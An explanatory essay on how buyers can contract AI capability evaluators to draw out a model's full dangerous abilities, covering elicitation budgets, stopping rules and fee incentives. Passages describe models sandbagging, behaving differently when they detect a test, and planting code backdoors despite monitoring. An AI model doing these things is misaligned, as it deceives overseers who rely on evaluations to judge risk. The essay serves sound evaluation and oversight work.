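# Paying AI evaluators to find the most a model can do

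## Why a capability test shows a minimum

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The tests discussed here look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. The company that built the model (the developer) usually runs them before release, often with help from outside firms, nonprofits or government institutes. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and how heavily to guard it.

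*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes capability evaluations from safeguard tests, which look for ways around a model's protections, and from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A model that refuses every request for help with a cyberattack has good safeguards, but it may still be very capable of hacking. Someone who stole a copy of the model, or a user who found a way past the refusals, could use that ability.

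### From a feared harm to a score

Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it could bring the grid down, so they test it on stand-in tasks. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, divides this work into four steps and illustrates them with a study of sabotage by AI programmers. First, the evaluators name the harm and choose a way to measure it, which in this study is the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that a model inserts into a company's code. Second, they choose a stand-in task, in this study a set of programming problems on which the model tries to plant backdoors despite monitoring. The third step is elicitation, in which a red team (people who play the attacker) prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks. Fourth, the evaluators extrapolate from the stand-in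 task to a cautious estimate for the real setting.

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance. It takes skill, because a plain question draws out only part of what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ways to get more. Evaluators can write prompts that push the model to plan, give it a command line or web access, or have it generate many answers and keep the best. They can put the model in a scaffold, which is software that lets it work in repeated steps and see the results of each. They can also train it further on the task, which is called fine-tuning. AISI says such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

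Some buyers, such as a company choosing a customer-service model, care about typical rather than best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts work towards measuring typical performance as elicitation too, but the two goals need different tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that only an average needs a large sample. Evaluators looking for the upper limit can use a handful of tasks, and a person can step in when a CAPTCHA or a broken server stops the model for reasons unrelated to its skill. A contract for a dangerous-capability test should state that the aim is best performance, because otherwise an evaluator could run the default settings and report the mean without being dishonest.

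Under developers' safety frameworks, internal teams usually test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. If the model crosses it, the company has to apply mitigations and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI reported that preliminary results for its Astra model were strong enough that it could not rule out this level, and it scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls. Because a test shows only the minimum a model can do, OpenAI was right not to wait for proof that Astra had reached the threshold.

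### What a success proves and what a failure proves

A model that completes a task can do it, but a failure shows only that one set-up did not work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude from this that evaluations can set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one, because better prompts, better tools or more training might always turn a failure into a success.

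The floor is the performance that someone has demonstrated so far, and the ceiling is the best performance that anyone could reach within a stated budget of money, time and computing. Under-elicitation means stopping the work too early, so that the reported floor is well below the ceiling. Barnett and Thiergart give an old but clear example. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in a published benchmark, then 100% over repeated attempts after another team built it a better scaffold. The 5% was a valid floor, but it underestimated the ceiling by a factor of twenty.

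A null result means that an evaluator looked for a capability and did not find it. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that the OpenAI model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in one of the firm's hacking suites, against 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. This shows that Astra did not solve the Elite challenges with Irregular's tools and budget. To conclude that it cannot solve them, a reader would also have to assume that no one else's tools and budget would be enough. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

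Successes need checking too. A model may have met the test questions in its training data, a problem that most developers neither track nor disclose, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It may have cheated, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment. Or the success may be due largely to the tools around the model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, put a very small model into a pipeline of hand-built bug-finding tools, and the pipeline found all nine weaknesses they had planted in a program. Without the hand-built tools, the same model found none that a crash could confirm. They conclude that hacking capability is a property of the model, the scaffold and the test procedure together. A buyer who worries about attackers should still take the pipeline's result seriously, since attackers can build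 tools too, but should ask how much the tools achieve with a different model or with none.

Some failures are more informative than others. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, sorts them by how easily someone could fix them. It calls a failure "spurious" when the cause is a bug, a refusal, or a habit such as submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. METR advises evaluators to fix these and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix. For example, a model may keep reasoning wrongly about a tricky technical concept even after the evaluator has tried to train the mistake away on practice tasks. METR also has a class of "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task may hurt performance on another. A null result made up of real failures is much better evidence of a model's limits than one made up of refusals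 and crashes. However, METR offered the scheme as an informed guess and had not confirmed it by experiment.

### When a null result can stand as an upper bound

Redwood Research appears to contradict Barnett and Thiergart on whether a failed search can ever show that a model is safe. The Redwood Research essay defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on what a model can do, but Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations cannot produce such a bound. Their positions are much closer once evaluators state whose efforts the bound is supposed to cover.

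To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators need to know what likely attackers could get out of the model, not everything it could do. A red team can stand in for those attackers. If the team is stronger than the attackers and still fails, the attackers would probably fail too. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors outnumber the likely pool of such people and are probably more skilled.

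The inference holds only if evaluators are at least as good at elicitation as attackers. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for companies with the most capable general-purpose models, requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors and the tools the model is likely to have in use. Evaluators can have an advantage over attackers, chiefly through permission to fine-tune the model and access to a version without safety training. They lose that advantage if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leak or the developer publishes them, because attackers can then do whatever the evaluators did, for as long as they like.

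The argument also holds only if the model and its surroundings do not change, so Redwood Research limits it to what it calls stationary deployments. When better scaffolds or training methods appear, the developer has to test again. This approach probably can't work at all for a model with public weights, because no red team can match what the whole machine-learning research community can do over several years.

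The test must also have been the right one. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart list what a developer must assume for a null result to be reassuring. Besides adequate elicitation, they include comprehensive threat modelling, meaning that the evaluators have thought of every route to harm an attacker could find, and the validity of the stand-in task. For the task to be valid, success at it must be necessary for the harm, so that a model that fails the task cannot cause the harm. If another path to a working weapon bypasses the tested skill, the failure means little.

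Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle meet these conditions when testing for misuse, but doubt that anyone does now. Evaluators can outdo amateurs but may not be able to outdo a state's hackers, and they have no good way of knowing because the extent of those hackers' abilities is secret.

The argument is much weaker when the concern is a model acting on its own, because there is no human attacker to outdo and the relevant limit is whatever the model itself can do. Redwood Research suggests fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task and arguing that the training would have removed any underperformance. This is plausible when people can recognise or demonstrate good work, but not when the model is better than its graders or its best strategies wouldn't occur to a human. Experimenters can test an elicitation method on models whose abilities they have deliberately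 hidden, but only for abilities they already know how to elicit.

Some hold that no test could supply a strict upper bound on what a model can do, however hard the evaluator works. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues this formally, from the axiom that an agent's output depends on its input only through what the agent perceives. The axiom also applies to evaluators, so an evaluator that cannot perceive a distinction cannot test for it, and the passing grade it gives won't show that a more perceptive evaluator was needed. A second evaluator brought in to check the first would have the same limitation. The result is of limited use to someone drafting a contract, but it does rule out stating flatly in a report that the model is incapable of something.

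A capability test can still support the conditional claim that attackers of a given strength, using current tools and without access to the weights, would probably not get the model past a given level before the next round of tests. METR asks evaluators to sign a similar statement. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, that they think another team is unlikely to do significantly better, and that their safety margin covers what later work might add.

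### Three reasons for a low score

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluator did too little to bring it out, or that the model is deliberately performing poorly, which is called sandbagging. A model could sandbag on its own after working out that it is being tested. A developer could also train it to fail the particular tasks on the test while keeping most of the underlying skill. METR gives the possibility of such training as one reason why outside evaluators should do their own active elicitation.

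A low score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks an ability or is underperforming. To detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, Redwood Research suggests looking for results that break the trend from earlier models, or for a model that fails easy problems but solves hard ones. If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, the drop stands out, and if it sandbags on many, ordinary training is likely to remove the habit. But the trend for a dangerous ability may be too irregular to reveal a drop. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models can behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and that a model may notice it is being tested without mentioning it.

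A model that refuses a hacking task because of its safety training is neither incapable nor scheming, and an evaluator who records the refusal as a failure has under-elicited the model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists under-elicitation and deception by the model as separate risks, but the remedies it gives (more computing at test time, better tools, and fine-tuning) help against both.

A test can understate what a model can do for several reasons, and the one a buyer can do the most about is under-elicitation, where the evaluator fails to draw out the model's full ability. This can happen even when the evaluator acts in good faith and the model isn't hiding what it can do. An evaluator with a fixed fee and a deadline has to stop at some point, and the report may read much the same whether the result is close to the model's limit or far below it. The fee, the time allowed and the terms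 of the contract all affect when the evaluator stops.

### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams do much of the testing. They know the model best and have access to every version of it. Developers also hire specialist firms such as Irregular. Among nonprofits, METR focuses on whether models can carry out long tasks, including AI research, without human help. Governments have institutes too. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 advanced systems studied in about two years. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026, according to Riegler and colleagues, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and it lifted the order after the Center's researchers had tested the models' safeguards.

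The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of third-party assessment: confirming the developer's tests, applying independent methods, and lending expertise that the developer lacks. A buyer should know which of these is on offer. An assessor who reruns the developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring will catch errors in the arithmetic and the code, but will also repeat any under-elicitation. A review of documents can at least catch bad reasoning, such as "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence", which the Forum lists as a common flaw. The measured minimum can rise only if someone tries something new on the model.

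Whether a developer wants a high score depends on the test. High scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks help sell the product, so the company has good reason to search for the prompt and scaffold that produce them. A high score on a test of weapons knowledge or hacking may oblige the same company to delay a release or pay for costly safeguards. That incentive can lower the score even if nobody cheats, because the company may stop searching for a better set-up sooner than it would on a coding test. METR proposes a check for one of the cruder forms of gaming. Evaluators may discard or repeat runs that failed for spurious reasons, but if the score is significantly lower afterwards, that is evidence of gaming. An outside evaluator who hopes for another contract from the developer partly shares the developer's interest in the score.

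## Deciding how much effort to buy

A contract that asks only for "best efforts" lets the evaluator decide when to stop, and the buyer can't show afterwards that the work ended too early. The contract can instead specify which attacker's effort the evaluator should imitate, the budget in staff hours and computing, the methods the evaluator may use, and the rule for stopping. Anyone who reads the report can then check whether the evaluator kept to these terms.

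### Whose effort the evaluator imitates

The other terms depend on the attacker, so the buyer should first decide which kind of attacker to assume. AISI distinguishes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, their subject expertise (needed to write good prompts and recognise good answers) and the computing power they can afford. Whether they hold a copy of the model's weights matters at least as much. A buyer could translate these differences into contract terms roughly as follows.

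| Attacker | Access to the model | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The public product, refusals included | Plain prompts, the product's own tools, a small budget per attempt |
| Skilled criminal group | The public product and ways around its refusals | A version without refusals, purpose-built tools, many repeated attempts |
| State | As above, and possibly the weights | Subject experts, a large computing budget and fine-tuning as well |
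| Thief of the weights | A complete copy, for as long as they like | Fine-tuning on the dangerous task, and a safety margin for later improvements |

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers described a possible attacker in unusual detail. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had machine-learning skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the ability to collect data on harmful tasks, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. A buyer should also state what the attacker lacks, because an attacker who could build such a model would gain little from gpt-oss.

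For every attacker except the ordinary user, the evaluator needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Wallace and colleagues report that the released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats simply because it declined to answer. AISI ran the tests in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. Both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in. That result is much better evidence of what a thief, or a user who has got past the safeguards, could do than of what someone could do with the public product.

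A test at the largest budget can also cover poorer attackers, provided the evaluator records how much computing each success took. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), points out that results at high budgets are informative about well-funded actors and results at low budgets about everyone else. But if the poorer attacker wouldn't have the tools or fine-tuning used in the test, the evaluator has to run it again without them.

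### Staff hours and computing

METR published guidelines for elicitation in 2024 and includes them in its *Resources* collection. There it hoped that a small team with some experience and its tools in place could follow them within a month. It warned that finding and correcting a model's failures may still take a great deal of labour, so a short testing period can make the work impossible whatever the fee. Hours are also easy to pad, so a buyer who sets a minimum number should ask for a log of what the evaluator tried.

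Computing is easier to specify. The usual unit is the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tests with much larger budgets than normal. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $7,000, far less than a month of a small team's time, so capping tokens is probably the wrong way to save money.

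The right number of tokens depends on how long the dangerous task would take a skilled person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared that time with the fewest tokens any model had needed, using 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. A one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A buyer who fears an intrusion on that scale but pays for only 2 million tokens per attempt can expect a null result because the budget is too small. The relationship is loose, though, and AISI has tested it only on hacking and software tasks.

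Some published scores come from tests with deliberately low limits. AISI caps one of its regular measurements at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. Without the cap, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. The cap makes models comparable but understates what they can all do. AISI reports that, for the strongest models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A buyer can ask for both figures but should base a safety decision on the larger.

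The contract also needs to specify how many attempts the evaluator will make. In May 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, an AISI network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If the true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who made one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing no success, and one who made three would have had a 34% chance. Even ten straight failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26%. A few attempts are enough only when the model is far more capable than the task requires. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, the network in AISI's December test, in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

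### What each method adds

McFadyen and colleagues made the broadest recent measurements of the effect of extra computing. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five public tests, with five attempts per task with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five without. The software summarised earlier work when a run grew too long for the model's memory, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. The table gives the average gain over the largest budget that published tests normally use.

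| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Raised budget | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

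The two software tests showed small gains, but their usual budgets were already large and the study less than doubled them. When AISI instead measured the rise from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the same two tests went up by about 25%, so extra computing does help there. HealthBench is the real exception. AISI explains that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit. The gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath the average gain was 11.7 points, give or take 11.

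Letting the model answer again raised scores on all five tests, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told that an answer was wrong and 9 when it wasn't. The contract should therefore state whether the evaluator may give such feedback. Feedback is realistic for hacking, since an attacker soon finds out whether an exploit works, but much less so for a biological protocol, where checking an answer could take weeks in a laboratory.

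An evaluator can also divide one budget among several fresh attempts. On HealthBench, ten short attempts raised the share of questions with at least one good answer from 50% to 78% at the same total cost. Newer models generally gain less from this. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Since nobody knows beforehand which approach will work better for a new model, an evaluator should try both on a few tasks before spending most of the money.

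In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to answer questions from specialist data sets, including laboratory protocols to which they had added errors. Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing. Its score on the long-form threat questions rose from zero to above the expert baseline, but it remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. OpenAI cared most about how the model compared with its own o3, which it had already judged below its "High" risk level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others.

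The same approach did little to improve hacking. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. On professional-level challenges held back from training, the improvement was within the margin of error. Imitating a stronger model's solutions, or generating several possible next steps and choosing the best, added at most four points. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it had hints, so those tests could not have detected a modest improvement.

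OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the larger model did not reach High in biology or hacking, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI's own staff tested a model the company was preparing to release, which is a reason for caution. But they specified the attacker they assumed and listed what they had left out, including more elaborate scaffolds and further training on the biology documents they had filtered out. Another team could try both with the published weights.

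Older experiments disagree about how much an outsider can add. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposed the unit behind AISI's five- to twentyfold figure: the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. GPT-4 Turbo's twentyfold gain came in Google's Project Naptime (2024), after engineers gave the model tools such as a debugger and a code browser. METR (2024) got a much smaller effect with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, tested on a mixture of fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's own post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, had raised scores by 26 points, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, while METR's changes to prompts and tools made no statistically significant difference. Different starting points probably explain most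 of the disagreement. Naptime's engineers supplied tools that the task plainly needed, whereas METR was trying to improve agents that already worked.

### When the evaluator may stop

A contract can adopt the stopping rule in METR's guidelines almost unchanged. METR separates the tasks into a practice set and a test set so that the evaluator can't tune the model to the questions that produce the score. The evaluator starts by giving the model basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, a command line, and some way to handle long tasks. The evaluator then runs the practice set, identifies the most important causes of failure, works on them, and runs the set again.

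The evaluator may end this cycle only when no spurious (easily fixed) failures are left and it has dealt with every major type of remaining failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. It then runs the test set. Spurious failures still don't count against the model, but a real limitation that survived the practice work does. For tradeoffs, the evaluator can patch each case, or work on the problem during practice and accept the failures that remain.

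The number five is a convention. A bigger weakness is that the evaluator decides which failures are real and which are spurious. An evaluator who wants to finish can call a spurious failure real, and one who calls too many failures spurious will overstate what the model can do. METR's criteria limit this discretion. The habit behind a spurious failure should be one that a careful person with no expertise in the subject could recognise and correct, and it should recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task is easier than it is. METR also wants a written explanation for each failed test run, so that a third party can read the transcripts and challenge the label.

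In the hacking half of the gpt-oss study, the conclusion depends heavily on how the failures are labelled. Wallace and colleagues describe failures such as misunderstanding the time limits on tools, guessing after giving up too soon, and abandoning promising approaches. METR would class giving up with budget to spare as spurious, and abandoning approaches too easily as a tradeoff. On that reading, the low scores are weaker evidence of low ability than they look. But the model still had these habits after long training on similar tasks, so they may be hard to fix. A scaffold that kept track of time and progress would have been an easy way to test this.

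AISI's protocol is a checklist for running elicitation experiments, mainly concerned with whether an apparent improvement is real. Researchers set a baseline, choose their method of analysis and run a small pilot. They keep test material out of the training data and watch for differences between the training and test sets. They look for gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and work through prompting techniques that might help. They record both successful and unsuccessful ideas in a common format, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the work as norms that are still developing. A buyer can't specify those in a contract but can require the record of unsuccessful ideas, which is some of the best evidence they will get that the evaluators searched for better techniques.

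Put together, the terms for a test of whether criminals could use a model to attack company networks might read like this:

> The evaluator will imitate a criminal group with skilled programmers and no access to the weights. The developer will supply a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The evaluator will spend at least 480 staff hours on elicitation (three people for a month) and make at least ten attempts at each test task, with a budget of at least 50 million tokens per attempt. It may use any prompt, tool or scaffold, any fine-tuning that the developer sells to customers, and feedback on whether an exploit worked. After meeting these minimums, it may stop once it has removed all spurious failures, worked on the five most important remaining causes of failure, and found no new successes in the last doubling of the token budget. If the money runs out first, the evaluator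 will state in its report which of these conditions it did not meet.

The numbers will change with the threat and the price of computing. The minimums matter most because a contract with only a maximum lets an evaluator stop on the second day.

### Reading a score against spending

Suppose an evaluator gives each of two models 40 tasks, with five attempts at each task. For each model, the evaluator records the share of the 200 attempts that succeed within a given cost per attempt. The figures are invented.

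| Spending allowed per attempt | $1 | $2 | $4 | $8 | $16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 16% | 21% | 27% | 32% |
| Model B | 10% | 18% | 22% | 22% | 22% |

Model A was still improving when the money ran out, with 10 of its 64 successes coming between $8 and $16. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of such a curve as the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which they calculate by dividing the gain over the last doubling by the base-10 logarithm of 2 (about 0.30). Model A gained 5 points over the last doubling, so its slope is about 17 points. They treat a slope under 1 point as weak remaining growth. In a test with 200 attempts, a single success during the last doubling adds half a point, which gives a slope of about 1.7 points, so the "no new successes" condition in the specimen contract is about as strict as their limit.

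The evaluator can report that Model A succeeded in 32% of attempts at $16 each with the listed methods, and that its score was still rising by about 17 points per tenfold increase in spending. It shouldn't report 32% as the model's level. If the buyer's danger line is 50%, the model would cross it at roughly $190 per attempt if the trend continued, and many criminals could pay that. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of tokens did add about the same number of points, but a projection more than ten times beyond the data could easily be wrong. Letting the 136 unsuccessful attempts continue to $200 each would cost at most about $25,000. If the decision depends on the 50% line, the buyer should pay for these longer attempts or assume that the model can cross it.

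Model B levels off at 22%, but this may not be its limit. The attempts may have ended before spending their full budget. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92% to 100% stopped because the model kept repeating an answer, and few ran out of tokens. A turn limit or timeout can also produce a flat line. The evaluator should therefore report how much the failed attempts used as well as how much they were allowed.

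The score may also flatten because of a gap in task lengths. Longer tasks need more tokens, so on a test made up of one-hour and one-week tasks, the score can level off once the model has solved the short ones, then rise again at a budget nobody tried. Or the evaluator may have spent the extra money on the wrong method. HealthBench scores barely moved as single runs grew longer, but fresh attempts helped a great deal. A better scaffold could also raise scores at every budget, and more compute on the old scaffold wouldn't reveal that, so the best score is worth plotting against staff hours too. If it jumped in the final week of work, another week might well have raised it again.

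AISI and Irregular suggest another way to choose a budget, based on the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost per success is high at small budgets, because almost nothing succeeds, and rises again at large ones, because failing runs continue for longer. AISI recommends finding the budget where it is lowest. That is a sensible estimate of what an economical attacker would spend, but it is too low for an attacker who needs only one success against a valuable target, since a state could pay far more than the most efficient price.

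### Signs of under-elicitation in a report

Without rerunning anything, a buyer can check a finished report for signs that the work stopped early. Planting a hidden ability in a test model and offering outsiders a prize for a higher score are stronger checks, but they cost much more. Several of the signs below come from METR's list of red flags, and the rest follow from the experiments on computing.

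- The report gives one score per model and omits the limits on tokens, turns or time.
- The score was still rising at the largest budget, or many failed attempts ended because they reached a limit.
- Refusals, crashes and formatting errors count as failures.
- The report doesn't explain why individual attempts failed, or mention any technique that the evaluator tried and dropped.
- The model fails many easy tasks. Success should fall from nearly always on the easiest tasks to almost never on the hardest, and a low rate at the easy end suggests a faulty set-up.
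- Results on one task swing wildly. METR's example is an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The cause may be an ambiguous task or a tool that sometimes breaks.
- Practice scores are much higher than test scores, which may mean that the evaluator tuned the model too closely to the practice tasks.
- A well-known older model, put through the same procedure, scores lower than other testers have found.
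- The new model is noticeably worse than its predecessor at basics such as following instructions and using tools.

The last sign applies to general competence, not to single tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, even though their overall scores rose. A few such reversals are normal, but a buyer should ask for the transcripts if a new model's overall score is lower than its predecessor's.

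## Setting the fee

A contract can require a minimum number of hours, attempts and tokens, but how the buyer pays largely determines how carefully evaluators do that work and what they do beyond it.

With a flat fee, every hour of work reduces the evaluator's profit. Suppose a buyer pays $20,000 for a test, and an hour of staff time costs the evaluator $200. An evaluator who stops after 10 hours keeps $18,000, and one who works for 100 hours keeps nothing. If neither finds the capability, the buyer gets the same null result from both. Logs and transcripts help the buyer tell them apart, but they are better evidence of how much an evaluator did than of how hard they thought.

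Setting the fee is hard because the buyer sees the outcome but not the work behind it, which economists call a problem of hidden effort. The outcome also depends partly on things the evaluator doesn't control, such as whether the model has the capability. Many trades usually handle this by paying for results, as a shop does when it pays its staff commission. That is harder here, because an evaluator may work hard and find nothing, and one who is paid more for finding something may exaggerate what they found.

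### Paying only for what the buyer can count

A buyer might instead pay for the parts of the job that are easy to count, such as tasks run, tokens used or pages written. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how this can make the work worse. They begin with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so teachers who want the money have a reason to spend more time on basic skills and less on the rest. Critics of the proposal said a fixed wage would be better, and Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out conditions under which the critics are right.

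In their model, a worker divides attention between a task that nobody can measure and one that the employer can measure, perhaps imperfectly. The worker's pay is a fixed sum plus a rate multiplied by the measured output. Pay aside, the worker doesn't mind how the hours are split between the two tasks. The worker will do some work without any incentive, because not all work is unpleasant. The job is worthless to the employer if the unmeasured task gets no attention.

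If the rate is above zero, the worker spends all their time on the measured task, and the job is worthless. If it is below zero, they neglect the measured task and do less work overall. If it is zero, they don't mind how they split their time and will follow the employer's instructions, so both tasks get done. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

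Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why contracts for home improvements seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a builder hurrying to earn the bonus would neglect both. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so bonuses for punctuality are common in their contracts. Capability testing is closer to home improvement, since much of what makes elicitation good (reading transcripts closely, thinking of a better scaffold) is hard to specify in advance. An evaluator who earned a fixed sum per task would probably run more tasks on default settings, which would establish a minimum for what the model can do but reveal very little about the maximum.

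The argument is weaker when doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, because rewarding the first then brings more of both. This is probably true of the written explanation that METR wants for each failed run, since writing an honest one requires reading the transcript, which is part of finding a fix. A buyer who wants to base payment on a count should count explained failures rather than tokens.

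A buyer can also restrict what else the evaluator does. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing competing attractions, and that removing them is most useful when performance is hard to measure. For example, CMS's *Statement of Work* (2025) for private firms that audit payments by Medicare, the US public health insurer, requires a project manager dedicated to the contract and makes key staff get permission to work on most other business. In a capability test, the buyer could name the two or three people whose skill it is paying for and require them to work on nothing else for the month.

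### How long an evaluator will search

A short calculation gives a sense of how large a reward has to be before it changes anything. Let *p* be the probability that the AI model has the capability. If it does, *e* hours of work find it with probability 1 − exp(−*ke*), where *k* is the speed of the search. An hour costs the evaluator *c*. A find earns a bonus *b* but loses the evaluator future business worth *R*, because the developer may hire someone more agreeable next time. On top of any fixed fee, the evaluator can then expect to make

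*p*(1 − exp(−*ke*))(*b* − *R*) − *ce*.

One more hour is worth working as long as the extra chance of a find, multiplied by *b* − *R*, is greater than *c*. The evaluator's best choice is therefore to stop at

*e* = ln(*kp*(*b* − *R*)/*c*)/*k*,

where that is positive, and otherwise to do no more than the contract requires.

In an invented example, the capability has a 30% chance of existing, the search speed is 0.02, the hourly cost is $200, the bonus is $200,000 and the loss in future business is $50,000. The expression inside the logarithm is 0.02 × 0.3 × $150,000 ÷ $200, or 4.5. Its logarithm is about 1.5, and dividing by 0.02 gives about 75 hours. This assumes that the evaluator commits to the hours in advance. If they could stop as soon as they found something, they would be willing to search for up to 90 hours.

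With no bonus, the evaluator does only the contractual minimum. The first hour of searching beyond that costs $200 in staff time. It also has a 0.6% chance of producing a find that would cost the evaluator $50,000 in future business, an expected loss of $300. The risk of losing business therefore discourages the evaluator more than the wages do. Even if the developer would not withdraw business over a find, an extra hour would still cost $200 and earn nothing.

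The table shows how much a null result is worth after different amounts of work, and how large a bonus would make each amount the evaluator's best choice.

| Hours of search | Chance of finding the capability if it exists | Chance it exists despite a null result | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 26% | $91,000 |
| 35 | 50% | 18% | $117,000 |
| 75 | 78% | 9% | $199,000 |
| 100 | 86% | 5% | $296,000 |
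| 200 | 98% | 1% | $1.87 million |

After 10 hours the buyer has learned almost nothing. The chance of a dangerous capability was 30% before the test and is 26% afterwards.

With these values, a bonus below about $83,000 doesn't buy even the first hour, because it has to cover the lost business as well as the staff time. After that, each further 35 hours requires *b* − *R* to double. A bonus is also an expensive way to buy time. The evaluator has a 23% chance of earning the $200,000, so the buyer can expect to pay about $47,000 for 75 hours that cost the evaluator $15,000. An evaluator who expects that income should accept a lower fixed fee, but a small firm may not want to depend on a payment it has about a three in four chance of not receiving.

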